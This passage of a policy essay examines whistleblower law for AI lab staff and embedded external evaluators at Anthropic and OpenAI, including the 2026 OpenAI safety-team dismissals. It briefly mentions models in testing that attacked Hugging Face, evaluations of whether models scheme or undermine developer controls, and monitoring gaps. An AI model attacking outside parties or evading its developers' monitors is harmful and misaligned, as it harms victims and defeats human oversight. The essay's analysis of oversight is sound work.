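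California could argue that its rules on retaliation should remain in force because they regulate employment, not the development of models. If that argument failed, a covered employee in California would lose the right to report a catastrophic risk that broke no law. The marketer would be less affected, because the draft would impose similar transparency duties on developers and protect people who report breaches.

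### Europe's directive and reporting channel

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors, shareholders and former staff. LawAI notes that it also protects whistleblowers' relatives, whereas SB 53 does not. Protecting relatives would be valuable around San Francisco, where both spouses often work in AI and a company could retaliate against one for what the other reported.

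Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It does not protect warnings about lawful dangers in general, but an engineer who expected a danger to kill 40 people could report that her employer had failed in its duty under the Act to assess and reduce serious risks. She would not have to show that the expected deaths exceeded a threshold.

The EU's AI Office, which oversees those developers, has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch suggest that American employees might use it if they cannot find an equally expert authority at home. The office could use the information to investigate a company that sells its models in Europe. But the directive would do little for an employee fired by an American company in San Francisco, and the AI Office is probably not a "federal authority" under SB 53. An employee who wants protection from retaliation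 should therefore also take the warning to California's attorney general.

### Securities law and Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company went public in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders or breaches of securities rules to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a superior. An employee who wins a case can get the job back, along with lost pay, interest and compensation for other losses. The company cannot force the case into arbitration.

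The act covers a warning that a model is dangerous only if the danger is connected to one of these offences. But listed companies must tell investors about serious risks to the business. If Anthropic told shareholders that it had fixed a flaw in its models, an engineer who knew it had not could report that the company was misleading investors. She would have a stronger case if the flaw could lead to expensive lawsuits or a ban on sales, because investors would then clearly care about it.

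OpenAI's staff will not have the whistleblower protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act until the company lists its shares. Employees of Google and Meta have had it for years because both companies are listed. OpenAI's staff can already report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law that also covers private companies. The anonymous 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements relied on a commission rule under that law.

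| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | Employees | No |
| California's SB 53 | Covered employees | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Yes, even if only one person is in danger |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
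| EU directive | Most people who learn of a breach through their work | No, but the AI Act makes it illegal to neglect many serious risks |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | No |

### Known use of the laws

No court ruling on SB 53's whistleblower section has become public, so nobody knows how broadly judges will define a covered employee or what damages they will award. Employees may have made reports the public has not heard about, because the act exempts those reports from California's public records law. The exemption helps protect employees, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the attorney general acted on their reports.

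From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized summary of the reports his office has reviewed. Very few reports could mean that developers are behaving well, that staff are afraid to come forward, or that few staff meet the act's conditions.

Bonta's lawsuit over the July attack offers a little evidence about how his office gets its information. He says OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to his office. Many employees must have known about at least some of these incidents, but he has not said that any employee reported one.

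## Staff contact with outside evaluators and the 2026 OpenAI dismissals

An employee who worries about a model may find it easier to talk to an outside evaluator, such as METR, than to an attorney general, because evaluators understand the technology and the developer has usually invited them in. But a private evaluator cannot issue subpoenas, so it learns only what the company shows it and what staff are allowed to say.

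### Why evaluators need to talk to staff

Until recently, evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Testing a model cannot show whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs, or how managers respond to an alarm.

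Staff can often answer those questions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Interviews can reveal facts that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention, for example, that a monitor had worked for months but nobody had read its alerts.

Developers have also controlled what evaluators could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models but decided which non-public information METR could disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out stricter terms, under which the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications. The sample contract also made its own terms confidential.

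Some secrecy is reasonable, because an evaluator that knows the weaknesses of unreleased models is an obvious target for attackers. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### The dismissals

OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

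On 12 September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the promise with what followed. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

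The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), it was addressed to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The three researchers denied wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied telling The Information, a technology publication, about concerns that OpenAI might struggle to monitor its new Astra model. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors much less access, and that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

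OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Each researcher described the reasons for the dismissals differently. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure advanced models could still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He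 believed OpenAI had fired the researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it gave no specific reasons and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something OpenAI wanted to keep private. Wang's account of her own case doesn't involve evaluators, so saying that OpenAI fired three people for talking to METR would be too simple. But OpenAI has asked the public to trust its conclusion without showing the evidence. The published accounts leave out what Korbak told METR, whether a manager had approved it and which rule the disclosure broke. It would also help to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules,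 because the researchers' suspicion would be much more plausible if it usually gave them a warning.

### Would California's whistleblower laws protect them?

No court has decided whether SB 53 can protect a warning to a private evaluator. On the facts reported so far, a warning to METR probably does not qualify, because METR is a private nonprofit, not the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. LawAI notes that California's general law, section 1102.5, also protects statements to a public body conducting an inquiry. METR was conducting an inquiry, but it is not a public body.

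Under the wording of both laws, a colleague whose job is to investigate must be an employee. That counts against an argument Korbak could make, that telling METR was like telling such a colleague. The argument has some appeal because OpenAI had itself chosen METR to investigate.

A report to the right person must also concern a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Much of what a technical contact tells an evaluator, such as how to read a set of logs, would concern neither.

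Some additional facts could change the answer:

- **An earlier report to a manager.** If Korbak had already warned a superior about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, that warning would be protected. If he showed that it contributed to his dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI.
- **Fear of a report to the government.** Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to retaliate because it believes an employee may go to the authorities. Bonta served his subpoena on OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals. The timing alone proves nothing, but a message in which managers worried about what Korbak might tell Bonta's office would be important evidence.
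- **A government role for METR.** If METR had been gathering evidence on behalf of an agency, a court might treat a disclosure to METR as a disclosure to that agency.
- **Written approval.** If OpenAI had approved what Korbak shared, whistleblower law would still not cover the disclosure, but the company's stated reason for firing him would look much weaker.

Balesni has the same difficulty as Korbak if OpenAI's complaint is about material he shared with other companies. Wang would have to show that she had made a protected report and that the email allegation was not the real reason she was dismissed. The letter to the SSC does not help any of them challenge their dismissals, because they sent it afterwards.

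The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably leave this gap open, since it also omits private evaluators from the recipients of protected disclosures. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect evaluators themselves, even those who take part in a government investigation. That could soon matter if METR gives information to the FTC's inquiry, because a developer that disliked METR's answers could end its access without breaking SB 53's whistleblower rules.

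### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a week after the OpenAI researchers' letter, announced that METR had started work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

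*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack.

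### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. OpenAI signed separate agreements with four organisations, each with a limited task.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's models and safety practices, with employee-like access | Its risk assessments, after limited redactions |
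| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Its findings, after redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A report after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
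| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is essential to the deal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on OpenAI's 2025 terms, which required approval before publication and kept the contract itself secret.

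Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a shorter, six-week pilot starting in early December. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. This is a serious limit because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

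The SSC will receive Transluce's full report without redactions. If OpenAI's executives do not resolve a dispute over access or redactions, Transluce can take it directly to the committee. The committee has no publicly known staff of its own, and this arrangement could give it technical evidence unfiltered by managers when it decides whether to halt a release.

#### Delay and payment

OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Security researchers often give software companies the same chance, because attackers could exploit a flaw published before it is fixed. The argument for delay is weaker for a finding that managers ignored a warning. Publishing that would not help an attacker, and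 a delay could keep it from the public until after the next release.

Payment is less of a problem than it could be, because Transluce and its staff are taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and office space. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors under its 2025 terms, and some declined. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. METR can afford to meet that condition because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

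Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent audit.

#### Less than employee access

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

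OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. On the published terms, METR has much broader access at Anthropic than any assessor has at OpenAI.

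### Can evaluators replace whistleblowers?

A team inside the company can discover problems without employees risking their jobs, because it can read logs and documents itself. It can also publish unwelcome findings. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models, and the report led to calls for new regulation.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can do what a bank supervisor does. A supervisor has legal authority over the bank, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an accountant with ties that close might have to give up an audit. Expelling METR would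 do Anthropic some harm, because the public would notice. That makes the arrangement useful, though much weaker than legal supervision.

Evaluators will still need employees to tell them where to look. Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that someone switched off a monitor during a dangerous test. She contacts Apollo, although she is not on OpenAI's list of staff approved to talk to it. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, so OpenAI would probably learn her name. Asking OpenAI for approval first would also identify her.

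Apollo could not publish the engineer's account without a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it, or independent proof. If the monitoring records showed the gap, Apollo could report it, subject to redactions. If the records were missing and OpenAI refused to confirm her account, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But the engineer would have put herself at risk, possibly for nothing, and SB 53 would probably not protect her for going to Apollo.

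She would be safer if she first told her manager or the attorney general, as long as the danger met the act's conditions. Her later conversation with Apollo would still lack protection, but OpenAI could not lawfully dismiss her for the earlier report.

Developers could remove much of this risk by letting evaluators speak privately to any employee and promising in writing not to punish staff for honest answers. California could also protect staff who report to qualified evaluators, provided that the evaluators keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details confidential. An evaluator could then serve as the independent organisation that "A Right to Warn" requested in 2024.

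OpenAI could start by explaining which rule Korbak broke. It had assigned him to talk to METR, so if he could lose his job over how he did it, colleagues without that assignment have good reason to say nothing.
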